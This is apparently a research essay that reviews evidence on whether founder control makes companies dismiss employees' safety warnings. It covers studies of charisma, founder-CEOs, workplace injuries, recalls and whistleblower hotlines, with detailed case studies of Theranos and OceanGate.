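The closest experimental evidence on whether awe of charismatic leaders silences doubters comes from *The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015), in which people responded to scenarios about different kinds of leaders. TED's *The dark side of charisma* reports that participants with a fictional charismatic boss suppressed their emotional reactions, whether the outcome in the scenario was good or bad. Leaders who showed individual consideration, meaning attention to each follower's needs, tended instead to encourage people to express emotion, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2015).

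Menges and colleagues measured whether people showed their feelings, not whether they withheld a warning. An employee can hide emotion and still report a problem. Hiding emotion could matter indirectly, because a warning delivered calmly may sound less urgent than it is. Menges has pointed to studies in which suppressing emotion used up mental resources and impaired thinking and memory, so an awestruck employee might also be worse at noticing a danger. But participants in these experiments had no danger to notice, so this is only a hypothesis.

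Surveys of real workplaces suggest the opposite. *Could transformational leadership predict employee voice behaviour?* (2022), a meta-analysis combining many studies, found that employees spoke up more under transformational leaders, who inspire people with a vision and attend to them as individuals. The average effect size was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.57), which is fairly strong for research of this kind.

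This may be partly because transformational leadership includes both charisma and individual consideration. If charisma makes people hold back and individual consideration makes them open up, a single score for both cannot isolate the effect of charisma. A charismatic founder who knows every engineer's name and asks about their work may hear far more objections than one who gives thrilling speeches and then disappears.

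The average also has weaknesses. It was higher in studies that used self-reported data, perhaps because employees who like their boss rate both the boss and their own frankness highly. Voice also includes helpful ideas, which an inspiring leader should attract easily. An employee who believes in the founder's mission might suggest ten improvements to a product without ever saying that it is too dangerous to sell.

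More recent work has refined the theory of awe, but experimental evidence on how awe affects warnings is still missing. *The Power and Peril of Awe in Leadership* (McGuire, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways in which leaders inspire awe: charisma, exceptional performance, new ways of seeing a problem, and self-sacrifice. A founder who gave up a salary to build a company that nobody thought possible could inspire awe in all four ways. The article offers a conceptual framework and does not test whether awe stops anyone from raising a concern.

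### From ordinary managers to founders

The experiments provide some evidence that power and powerlessness reduce communication. They do not test whether founder status or voting control adds to this effect, or whether charisma makes people withhold safety warnings. One can conclude from this research that founders silence dissent about risk only by assuming that founders feel more powerful than professional CEOs, or seem so to their employees, and that the effects carry over from puzzles and everyday complaints to warnings about danger.

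Because the stakes differ, a leader's power could have a larger or smaller effect in a company than in the experiments. Students lose nothing by speaking, so the effect might be much larger where a career is at risk. But an engineer who thinks people could die has a stronger reason to speak than a student with a clue to a fictional murder. Start-up employees also often hold shares or options, and someone whose savings depend on a successful launch may keep quiet even if the founder is neither powerful nor intimidating.

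Exhaustion could also explain some of the silence that observers blame on founders. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and Griffin, 2025) combines 84 studies, with 34,975 participants, on how burnout relates to speaking up. It does not cover the power of leaders, but a comparison of founder-led companies with others would need to account for burnout. Start-ups with long hours and little cash are more likely than old companies to have a founder in charge. If their employees raise fewer concerns, the cause may be the workload, in which case replacing the founder without hiring more people would not help.

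An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give working engineers the same account of a failed safety test and ask whether they would report it to a chief executive who wants to launch. They would randomly vary whether the chief executive founded the company, whether they control a majority of the votes, and how charismatic they sound. If voting control matters, fewer engineers should say they would report the failure to a chief executive who has it, even one who is not the founder. If founder status matters by itself, fewer should say they would report it to a founder, even one with no special voting power.

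Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 50% of engineers would report the failure to a professional CEO and 40% to a founder. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly

n = 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

engineers in each group. The murder mystery had 12 teams in each of the groups that produced its main result. An experiment of that size can detect only an enormous effect, so a failure to find a difference between founders and professional CEOs would not show that there was none.

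Even with 385 people per group, researchers would learn only what engineers think they would do, and engineers may be less willing to speak up in practice. To study real behaviour, researchers could survey the same employees before and after a sunset clause ends a founder's voting majority, asking each time how many safety concerns they had, how many they raised and what happened next. Asking the same questions of employees at similar companies whose founders kept control would help researchers avoid mistaking an industry-wide change for an effect of the founder losing the majority.

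## Statistical comparisons of founder-led and other companies

In statistical research, a founder-led company is usually one whose chief executive founded it, regardless of how many shareholder votes that person controls. Researchers have compared such companies with others on stock returns, investment, injuries and product recalls. Founder-led companies had more variable returns and, in one study of American workplaces, more injuries. These results are only indirect evidence about internal safety objections, because none of the researchers measured how often employees object to a danger or whether having a founder in charge changes what happens to their objections.

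### More variable results under founders

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested the idea that a powerful chief executive makes a company's results less predictable. A chief executive who has to win over colleagues ends up compromising, which evens out individual misjudgements. Suppose n executives each judge a project with a typical error of σ, and the company follows their average opinion. If their errors are independent, the decision's typical error is σ/√n, so four executives together make half the error of a founder who decides alone. If the four tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the error falls by only 21%. A founder who hires like-minded people therefore gains less from consulting them.

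The data covered 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999, and a founder was chief executive in 9% of the company-years. For each month, Adams and colleagues estimated a company's expected share return from the market's movement, then measured how far the actual return was above or below it. The average gap was 6.5 percentage points. After they accounted for size, age, industry, the chief executive's shareholding and other differences, the gap was 1.2 points larger under founders, an increase of 18.5%. In a separate test of how much each company's returns varied over the whole period, having a founder in charge was associated with about 22% more volatility.

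Chief executives' power had almost no effect in industries where factors such as regulation, competition and heavy equipment leave managers little freedom, as in oil refining. If safety decisions follow the same pattern, a founder's temperament should matter less in a tightly regulated industry. Adams and colleagues also found that results were no more variable at companies where the chief executive helped to choose the directors. They had doubted that this would matter much, because outside directors already depend on the chief executive for information about the company. A formally independent director may likewise hear about a failed test only if the founder mentions it.

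These results fit the prediction that founder control widens the spread of outcomes, but only for financial outcomes. They don't show how companies treat internal safety objections, because a share price can swing as easily after a bold product as after a company ignores an engineer's warning.

*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) covers 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002, of which 361 had a founder as chief executive at some point. The founders spent more than their successors at the same companies on research and development, by about 22% of the sample average, and on buildings and equipment, by about 38% of the average. An investor who bought equal amounts of all the founder-led companies would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard model of stock returns predicted, or 4.4% more after further adjustments.

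This weakly supports the claim that founders tolerate costs now for benefits later, which a safety delay also requires. The support is weak because a founder who loves spending on new products may still resent spending on tests of old ones. The sample also provides little evidence about founder control in the strict sense, since the median founder owned 6.7% of the company and only 13.6% of the founders owned more than a quarter. Unless they held high-vote shares, most of them could have lost a shareholder vote.

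Founders also appear to be more overconfident than professional CEOs. *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and their earnings forecasts were more often too high. Optimistic language could be salesmanship, so the study also looked at when chief executives cashed in their stock options, a choice that reflects their beliefs because their own money is at stake. This measure also pointed to overconfidence among founders. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, which surveyed Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risks, and it attributed the difference to overconfidence.

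*Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* found significantly fewer industrial accidents at companies with overconfident chief executives. The proposed reason is that these executives overspend on equipment and research, and newer equipment happens to be safer. The difference was largest at companies short of cash, where other chief executives would have cut back. An overconfident founder could therefore run a safe factory and still dismiss an engineer's warning that the product is dangerous.

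### Injuries under founders and other powerful executives

The most direct comparison of injuries under founders and other chief executives comes from *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021), which used 31,924 annual records from individual American workplaces between 2002 and 2011. The study distinguished several kinds of chief executive power. Injuries were more common under chief executives with "ownership power", which Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* (2021) explains as having founded the company. Workplaces whose chief executive also chaired the board had 1.75 fewer injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees. Injuries were also less common under chief executives with "expertise power", judged by how much of the talking they did on the company's conference calls.

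The difference between founders and board chairs shows that power at the top does not have a single effect on safety, which is a reason to study its sources separately. The label "ownership power" is misleading, though, because it would include a founder who had sold nearly all their shares but not an heir with 60% of the votes. The result concerns founders, and it does not show whether their votes affected the injuries. Founders might run companies that grow faster and employ more inexperienced workers, which could also affect injuries.

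Another problem is that employers compile the injury records. The researchers suggest that chief executives benefit personally from low injury rates, and that powerful ones are better at getting employees to take safety seriously. A chief executive with that motive and influence could also discourage employees from reporting injuries. Some of the apparent safety under powerful board chairs could therefore be due to unreported injuries.

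A study of chief executives' childhoods gives a clearer reason to think that a chief executive's power can help safety. According to Claims Journal (2026), Magnan, Qiu and Wang matched where chief executives had lived between the ages of five and 15 to records of natural disasters in each county. Companies whose chief executives came from the worst-hit places, the top tenth by economic damage, had about 24% fewer workplace injuries than comparable companies. The difference was clearest where the chief executive had more power over the board. Magnan's explanation, reported in Safety Solutions' *Do early-life natural disaster experiences shape safer workplaces?* (2026), is that less powerful chief executives back down when directors object to the cost of safety.

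If that is right, power amplifies the chief executive's existing priorities. A powerful chief executive could overrule a board that wants to save money on guardrails, but could also overrule one that wants to pay for them. The study covered somewhat more than 500 chief executives, so the top tenth was probably only around 50 people, and it did not compare founders with others. The result still fits the theory that a dominant leader can act on a warning despite opposition from people who would rather not pay to address it.

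The best evidence on the board's side of this relationship comes from a rule that forced some companies to adopt independent boards. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) compares changes in injury rates at these companies with changes at others over the same period. Relative to the other companies, injury rates fell by 9% of the sample average, and the chance of a workplace violating federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average. Because the affected companies did not choose to change their boards, these results can't be explained by only safety-minded companies appointing independent directors.

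This result suggests that directors who are independent of management make workplaces safer. It may not apply to a company with a controlling founder, who can replace a director who becomes inconvenient. The result is also compatible with the finding on board chairs, because a chief executive can chair a board whose other directors are mostly independent.

### Stock options and product recalls

Many of the objections that matter most concern products that could hurt customers, so research on recalls is more relevant to them than research on employee injuries. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies that paid a larger share of the chief executive's compensation in stock options were more likely to recall a product later, and recalled products more often. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the researchers studied two industries that the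 US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and averaged option pay over two years.

An option gains value when the share price rises, but if the price falls, its holder can lose only the option. Gilroy (2015), writing for the researchers' university, explains that boards grant options because they assume chief executives are naturally too cautious. The recall figures suggest that some of the extra risk reaches customers.

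The link between options and recalls was weaker under founders. It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that founders have fewer recalls. Suppose the relationship has the form

recall risk = a + b × options + c × founder + d × (options × founder)

where "founder" is 1 for a founder and 0 for anyone else. The finding is that b is positive and d is negative, so extra option pay raises the risk by less when a founder is in charge. Whether founders have more recalls at a given level of option pay also depends on c. In an invented example, raising option pay from low to high increases the yearly chance of a recall from 4% to 8% under professional CEOs and from 9% to 10% under founders. The link is weaker under founders, although they have more recalls at both levels.

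Options may do less to change a founder's behaviour because a founder who already owns a large stake loses money if a defective product lowers the share price. Long tenure may also help explain the difference. Wowak and colleagues also found a weaker link under chief executives with longer tenures, and the founders in Fahlenbrach's sample had been in charge for 16.4 years on average, against 6.4 for other chief executives.

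Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of whether a company listens to its engineers. A company may recall a product because it ignored an engineer until customers were hurt, or because it listened to one who found the defect after the launch. A company that suppresses the engineer's report may go years without a recall. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know who first noticed the defect and how long the company then took to act.

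### Pressure to meet earnings forecasts

Defenders of founder control argue that it shields companies from the stock market's demand for quick results. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) provides evidence that this demand can hurt people. The study compared companies that exactly met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company that just beats the forecast is more likely to have strained to reach it.

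The data covered 868 companies and 35,350 annual workplace records from 2002 to 2011. About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider, a trade publication. In a workforce of 10,000, that is about 46 more injuries a year. After Caskey and Ozel accounted for other differences, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at the companies that met or just beat forecasts. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes some safety costs.

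This is good evidence that commercial pressure is dangerous whoever runs the company. A supervisor who has to ship an order before the quarter ends may not want to hear that a machine needs repair, and the workers may know this. But founder control would not necessarily prevent the injuries. A founder with a majority of the votes can miss a forecast and keep control, but may still not want to miss it. Since Lee and colleagues found that founders' forecasts are more often too high, some founders may set targets that their employees can reach only by cutting corners.

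*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* by Bradley, Mao and Zhang found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially in industries with weaker unions. These companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. Analysts may therefore make workplaces safer by asking about accidents, but more dangerous by setting quarterly targets. A founder who can ignore investors avoids both pressures. A direct test would check whether the rise in injuries around forecasts is smaller at founder-controlled companies than at others of similar size in the same industry.

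### Why few hotline reports may mean fear

Internal hotline records are a closer measure of whether people speak up than injuries or recalls are. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs whistleblowing systems for over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Stubben and Welch counted a system as more active when employees made more reports, their reports contained more information, and managers followed up more often.

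Companies with more active internal whistleblowing systems faced fewer significant lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Internal Auditor, a trade magazine, says companies with more reports also had fewer and smaller government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) argue that more reports do not necessarily indicate more problems, and compare the companies to families in which a teenager does or does not talk about problems at the dinner table.

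The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and on how willing employees are to report them:

reports = problems × share of problems reported

Suppose one company has 100 problems and its employees report 60% of them, while another has 200 problems and its employees report 10%. The first receives 60 reports and the second 20. The second company has twice as many problems, and its management doesn't know about 180 of them, but a director who sees only the totals would think it was three times as safe. A fall in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret, because the company may have fixed its problems, or employees may have stopped reporting them after it fired the last person who did.

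A director can get some idea of why safety reports have fallen by comparing them with data that employees do not control. If hospital admissions from a factory rise while hotline reports fall, fear of reporting is a more likely explanation for the fall than improved safety.

Stubben and Welch's results do not show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-managed company may both encourage reports and treat people decently enough that few sue. Many of the reports also concern theft, harassment or financial manipulation. An engineer who disagrees with a founder about whether a design is safe may never report it through a hotline.

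They found that fast-growing companies, and those with weaker governance or internal controls, used their hotlines less. Founder-led companies tend to be younger and to invest more in growth, so they might well receive fewer reports than professionally run companies even if their founders had no effect on anyone's willingness to speak. To measure the founders' effect, a researcher would have to compare companies that were growing equally fast.

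### Obstacles to a fair comparison

A founder is more likely to stay in charge if the company is doing well, and may be forced out after a scandal, so comparing only the founders who remain with other chief executives would make founders look safer than they are. Founder-led companies also differ from others in ways that could affect both injuries and dissent. The table shows the typical company of each kind in Fahlenbrach's sample.

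| Median | Founder as chief executive | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Age of company | 20 years | 42 years |
| Total assets | $661 million | $1,360 million |
| Research spending as a share of assets | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly volatility of share price | 46% | 34% |
| Chief executive's time in office | 14 years | 5 years |

Founders were also concentrated in certain industries. In an average year, they ran about a quarter of the companies in electronics and healthcare, compared with about a tenth of the whole sample. These industries are risky for investors, but programming in an office is safer than working in a mine. A comparison that ignored industry could therefore make founders look better on injuries and worse on financial risk.

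A company's age may affect its injury risk less than one would expect. Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser (2014), in *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?*, found little overall correlation between a company's age and its risk of injuries serious enough to cause missed working days. If anything, newer companies were less likely to have such injuries. Their data came from Pennsylvania companies with a single site, so the finding may not apply to a young company with factories in ten countries.

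Whether a founder runs a company is not random, but researchers can partly correct for this by using a factor that affects whether a founder is in charge and has no other connection with the outcome. *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (2005), also by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, used the number of people who had founded a company and the proportion of them who had died. Death prevents a founder from being chief executive, and is presumably not caused by poor profits. They concluded that founders improve performance, and that the link does not exist only because successful companies keep their founders. A study of safety would need to use this method with care, because companies whose founders have died are mostly old and may have old machinery, which could injure people whoever is in charge.

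Researchers could also compare the same company before and after a founder is replaced as chief executive, since its products and most of its staff stay the same. Fahlenbrach's sample contained 123 cases in which a non-founder succeeded a founder. If researchers could match successions like these to hotline records, they could see whether employees reported more safety problems afterwards and whether managers acted on more of them. They would have to account for cases in which the board replaced the founder because of a safety problem, since reports might then rise for reasons other than the change of chief executive.

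Dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others, need a study of their own. The injury and recall research mainly compares types of chief executive, boards and pay, and much of it uses data that end in 2011. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that about 35% of the American companies that went public in 2025 had dual-class shares, up from about 10% in 2000. Founder-led technology companies account for much of the recent growth. Today's founders are therefore more likely than those in the older data to hold enough votes that no board or investor can overrule them, so the older findings are a poor guide to how they behave.

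Better statistical methods would not recover the warnings that companies suppressed. A company that keeps objections off the record will have fewer of them in its files than one that argues about every risk in writing. The samples of listed companies also leave out some of the best-known failures. Theranos and OceanGate were private, and Facebook went public only in 2012, after the injury data end.

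## Theranos and OceanGate: what happened to employees who objected

Theranos, a California company, sold blood tests. OceanGate, from Everett, Washington, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called the Titan. Founders ran both companies, and employees at each warned that its main product was unsafe. Theranos eventually voided tens of thousands of patients' test results. The Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board, including OceanGate's founder, Stockton Rush. Trial testimony and official investigations record in unusual detail who objected, whom they told and what the companies did next.

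### Who held power at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and was its chief executive until 2018. She promised investors a small machine that could run any ordinary blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. According to MedCity News, a 2013 letter set out a new share structure that would let her swap shares with one vote each for Class B shares with 100 votes each. A founder who holds all the 100-vote shares can outvote everyone else with just under 1% of all shares. The SEC (2018), the federal securities regulator, wrote in a complaint that the Class B shares gave Holmes "almost complete voting control".

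The directors could advise Holmes but could not make her follow their advice, according to California Healthline's *While Theranos' Board Can Give Advice*, which summarises a New York Times article. Some apparently did not want to overrule her anyway. In November 2015, after the Wall Street Journal had reported serious problems with the technology, Holmes sent the directors a rebuttal. James Mattis, a retired general on the board, replied by praising the "good work by you and your team" and asking whether directors could pass the material on to people who questioned them, according to a trial exhibit from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

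Holmes's second in command was Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), Theranos could barely pay its staff in 2009 until Balwani guaranteed a multimillion-dollar line of credit. He joined the company soon afterwards and came to oversee the laboratory that tested patients' blood. A laboratory worker with an objection therefore had to persuade Balwani, Holmes, or a board that Holmes could outvote.

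### Warnings from the laboratory

Theranos was due to start testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. Shortly before the launch, Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed the team checking whether tests worked on the company's device, the Edison, told Holmes that the device still had problems. According to Courthouse News, she testified that Holmes said she had made a promise to customers and didn't have much choice. Gangakhedkar resigned. According to the prosecution's brief, other scientists resigned because Theranos was going to use unreliable devices on patients. By the launch date, the company had not validated any test for patients on any version of its device.

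Holmes heard this objection and overruled it. She was under severe commercial pressure because Walgreens had made its next payment conditional on the launch. In November 2013, Balwani told her that Theranos had about $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week, so the money could run out in about seven and a half weeks. A professional CEO with the same contract and bank balance would also have been tempted to go ahead.

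Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director from April 2013, also warned Holmes before the launch that the tests on the company's own device were not ready. He raised further problems with her and Balwani over the following year, while they pushed staff to run more tests on the Edison. He testified that management cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care". He resigned in November 2014, saying he felt pressure to vouch for results he did not trust. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours for the company that year.

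Erika Cheung joined Theranos's laboratory straight from college in October 2013. Her job included quality control, which meant running samples with known contents through the machine and checking that the results fell within an acceptable range. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the federal appeals decision in the case, cites her testimony that about one in four of these checks failed. Courthouse News reports her testimony that thyroid and testosterone checks failed half the time, and that patients might as well have flipped a coin. That comparison goes too far, because a failed check does not mean that a patient received a wrong result, and the laboratory was supposed to set aside any device that failed. But a later laboratory director found several instances in 2014 and 2015 in which Theranos reported patients' results after its device had failed quality control.

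Cheung took the problem to Balwani in April 2014. He told her to process samples and leave testing problems to more qualified people. According to MassDevice, she testified that he also told her to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to keep her job. She did not go to Holmes, because she assumed her colleague Tyler Shultz, who knew Holmes through his family, was already doing so.

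Shultz had emailed Holmes on 11 April 2014 to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, the executive whose laboratory it criticised, and that Balwani belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science. Shultz also had a route to the board that almost no other junior employee could have had, because his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state, was a director. Cheung and Tyler Shultz explained their concerns to him over dinner, but according to Michigan Public (2022) he would not be persuaded at the time.

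Holmes heard these warnings from her laboratory director and a research manager, and received a written account from a junior employee. According to the prosecution's brief, even her brother escalated concerns. In private texts between Holmes and Balwani, one of them called the laboratory a "disaster zone".

### Lawyers, investigators and inspectors

Theranos took its harshest measures against Cheung and Shultz about a year after they left. In spring 2015, Holmes and Balwani learned that John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, was investigating the company. By May they had guessed that his sources included Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff. According to the prosecution's brief, Holmes tried to silence all three by threatening lawsuits.

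BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that a man waited in a car all day at Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, a well-known litigator. The letter accused her of stealing trade secrets. KRWG reports that, according to prosecutors, Holmes also hired private investigators to spy on Cheung. Shultz told a Boston College audience that investigators followed him too, and that he could not discuss the dispute with family or friends (Boston College, *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*). In Uproxx's *$400k And Years Of Harassment*, he estimates that his side spent between $400,000 and $500,000 on lawyers, which few laboratory assistants could have afforded.

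Holmes testified that her main concern was protecting trade secrets. She admitted that she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it. A start-up with one product may have a lot to lose if its secrets leak. But Holmes and Balwani had already rejected the warnings of 2013 and 2014, so the threats could not have changed how Theranos handled those warnings. The threats could only limit what outsiders learned and perhaps frighten employees who were still there.

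Theranos had also kept outside inspectors from seeing the main problem. Prosecutors said that in 2013 Holmes led regulators through the laboratory on a route that included only machines made by other companies. Another former laboratory director, Mark Pandori, testified that Theranos tested patients on its own machines but used other companies' machines for its proficiency tests, which are meant to independently check a laboratory's accuracy. Without an employee's help, an inspector might have concluded that the laboratory was sound.

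Longreads (2016) reports that Shultz complained anonymously in 2014 to the New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing programme. Cheung reported the company to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees blood-testing laboratories in the United States. CMS and the Food and Drug Administration inspected Theranos without warning in August and September 2015. In a 121-page report in January 2016, CMS described problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". At her trial, Holmes conceded that the report vindicated the quality-control concerns Cheung and Shultz had raised in 2014.

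Cheung's complaint may not have been the only reason for the inspections, since a reporter had been asking questions for months. Theranos had stopped using the Edison on patients by July 2015, before the inspections, but the inspectors forced the company to deal with the results it had already sent out.

Holmes hired Kingshuk Das to run the laboratory and respond to CMS. He told her that the Edison was unsuitable for patients and had apparently never worked properly. One sign was that it detected prostate markers in women. Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice instead of the device, much as she and Balwani had deflected earlier complaints. But this time federal rules required Theranos to act on the faults CMS had found. In March 2016, the company voided all 50,000 to 60,000 patient results that the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015.

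Rosendorff and Das held the same job, reported to the same founder and complained about the same device. Das had a regulator's backing, though he was not obviously more persuasive. The comparison is imperfect because the press had also exposed Theranos by 2016, but it suggests that Rosendorff needed an ally who could overrule Holmes more than he needed a way to reach her.

### What the courts decided

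A jury convicted Holmes of one count of conspiracy to defraud investors and three of wire fraud against individual investors. It acquitted her on the counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million between them. None of the charges was for retaliation, so neither jury decided whether Holmes and Balwani had treated their employees unlawfully.

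In her defence, Holmes testified that she had acted on information from her employees, and her lawyers had hinted that they would blame Balwani (Fortune, 2021). The lawyers presented Cheung as a junior worker who saw only a small part of the company. They pointed out that Rosendorff was responsible for patients' results under federal rules, and that he had said he would not have allowed a test he thought inherently unreliable. This is a fair challenge to Rosendorff, who stayed for more than a year after the launch, but it helps Holmes less because it doesn't explain why she dismissed the concerns he did raise.

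The appeals judges found that employees told Holmes and Balwani about the Edison's unreliability "in real time", and that the pair dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device. The judges agreed with the defence that parts of Rosendorff's and Das's testimony were expert opinion, to which the trial judge should have applied stricter rules. They considered the error harmless because both men would have qualified as experts.

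The courts never learned how many patients received wrong results. Prosecutors had demanded a working copy of the database that held Theranos's patient tests and quality-control data. They received a copy they could not open, and four days later the company took the original out of service, which made the data impossible to recover. The trial judge attributed the loss to deliberate acts by third parties, including Theranos's lawyers.

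The appeals court upheld Holmes's and Balwani's convictions in February 2025 and later refused to rehear the case. The Supreme Court then declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). In January, ABC News reported that Holmes had requested a commutation (*Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). In September, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) gave August 2027 as the date of the move.

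### Lochridge's objection at OceanGate

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, set out his objections to the Titan in an inspection report in January 2018, and the company fired him within days. According to CBS News, he filed a whistleblower complaint the next month with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He alleged that OceanGate had fired him for raising concerns about how it was developing and testing the Titan's first hull. OceanGate then sued him, alleging that he had broken a confidentiality agreement.

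The case ended in a settlement, and OSHA closed its investigation without resolving Lochridge's concerns about the hull. He had withdrawn his complaint because of the stress of the lawsuit, USAfrica (2025) reports. He told GeekWire in 2025 that OSHA had "let us down" and that it had received everything it needed.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists an ineffective whistleblower process among the factors in the disaster. Lochridge had complained under the Seaman's Protection Act, a law against punishing seamen who report safety problems. The Coast Guard's investigators criticised the delay in handling his complaint and recommended a new agreement between OSHA and the Coast Guard. Investigating a retaliation complaint means determining whether an employer punished someone unlawfully. Someone with the right expertise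 must also assess whether the submersible is safe, and Lochridge's case shows how easily that assessment can be missed when more than one agency is involved.

It is hard to know whether a faster investigation would have saved anyone, because Lochridge complained about the first hull, and OceanGate had replaced it by the time of the implosion. But his concerns about development and testing applied to the company's methods as well as to that hull, and investigators found much the same weaknesses in the second. If an agency had required an independent inspection in 2018, OceanGate would probably have found it harder to carry passengers in either hull.

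The investigators also found that OceanGate used the firing of senior staff and the threat of more firings to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. Lochridge's dismissal may therefore have silenced people who had nothing to do with his report. This finding is stronger evidence of suppression than the dismissal alone, since a company can fire someone for several reasons at once, but it does not show how many warnings employees held back.

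### How OceanGate missed the danger

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the Titan submersible's hull contained several anomalies and was not strong or durable enough, according to the Associated Press' *Faulty engineering led to implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* (2025). It also found that OceanGate had not tested the hull adequately and did not know how durable it was. In a statement carried by FOX 13 Seattle's *NTSB releases final report on Titan submersible implosion*, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the company's "inadequate engineering process".

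Employees can identify fewer problems to warn about when their company does not test its product. OceanGate never checked whether the finished carbon-fibre cylinder matched the values its designers had assumed, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* (2026), so it did not know how many dives to the depth of the Titanic the hull could survive. It relied on acoustic sensors to detect damage in time for the crew to surface, but had not tested whether the warning would come early enough.

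The sensors did pick up a possible warning a year before the disaster. As the Titan was coming up from a dive in 2022, those aboard heard a loud bang. OceanGate's team decided that the submersible had shifted in its frame. After analysing the recordings, the Coast Guard's investigators suspected that layers of the hull had begun to separate. OceanGate did nothing about the data and left the Titan outdoors in Newfoundland over the winter. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* attributes the outdoor storage to mounting financial pressure.

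Nobody pressed the point in 2022, possibly because of what had happened to Lochridge. The Coast Guard's finding about firings makes that plausible, but some employees may have sincerely believed the harmless explanation.

Rush argued that the Titan was too innovative for the usual certification process, in which an independent body checks a vessel against established standards. GeekWire reports that he also structured OceanGate to avoid American regulation and used legal threats against critics. His complaint about the rules had some merit. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's investigation, called for stronger oversight but also for "clear options" for operators trying ideas outside existing rules. An inventor can reasonably object that a standard written for steel doesn't suit carbon fibre, but that would be a reason to devise a different independent test, and OceanGate went without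 one.

The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that Rush's negligence contributed to the deaths of the four other people aboard the Titan, and said they would have referred him for criminal investigation had he survived. He piloted that last dive himself, which suggests that he trusted the submersible. After the report, OceanGate offered condolences to the families and said it had closed permanently and had cooperated with the inquiry.

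### Founder control and the other causes

The two companies responded to objections in similar ways, but the outside agencies had very different powers.

| | Theranos | OceanGate |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's power | Majority of votes through 100-vote shares | Founder, chief executive and pilot |
| What happened to objectors | Resigned, then faced legal threats | Dismissed, then sued |
| Agency that received the complaint | CMS, which could inspect the laboratory | OSHA, which handled a complaint of retaliation |
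| From first objection to last use of product | About 22 months (to July 2015) | About 65 months (to June 2023) |

Holmes had enough votes to prevent the directors from removing her. Those votes would have mattered only if the directors had turned against her, and George Shultz sided with her even after his own grandson warned him. Her personal authority therefore seems to have blocked the warnings before her votes were needed, as Hamdani and Kastiel's account of superstar chief executives would predict. The SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018) records that Holmes gave up her voting majority in a settlement with the agency, without admitting or denying its allegations. Theranos had already closed its laboratory by then, so nobody can tell whether employees would have been heard more easily after she lost control.

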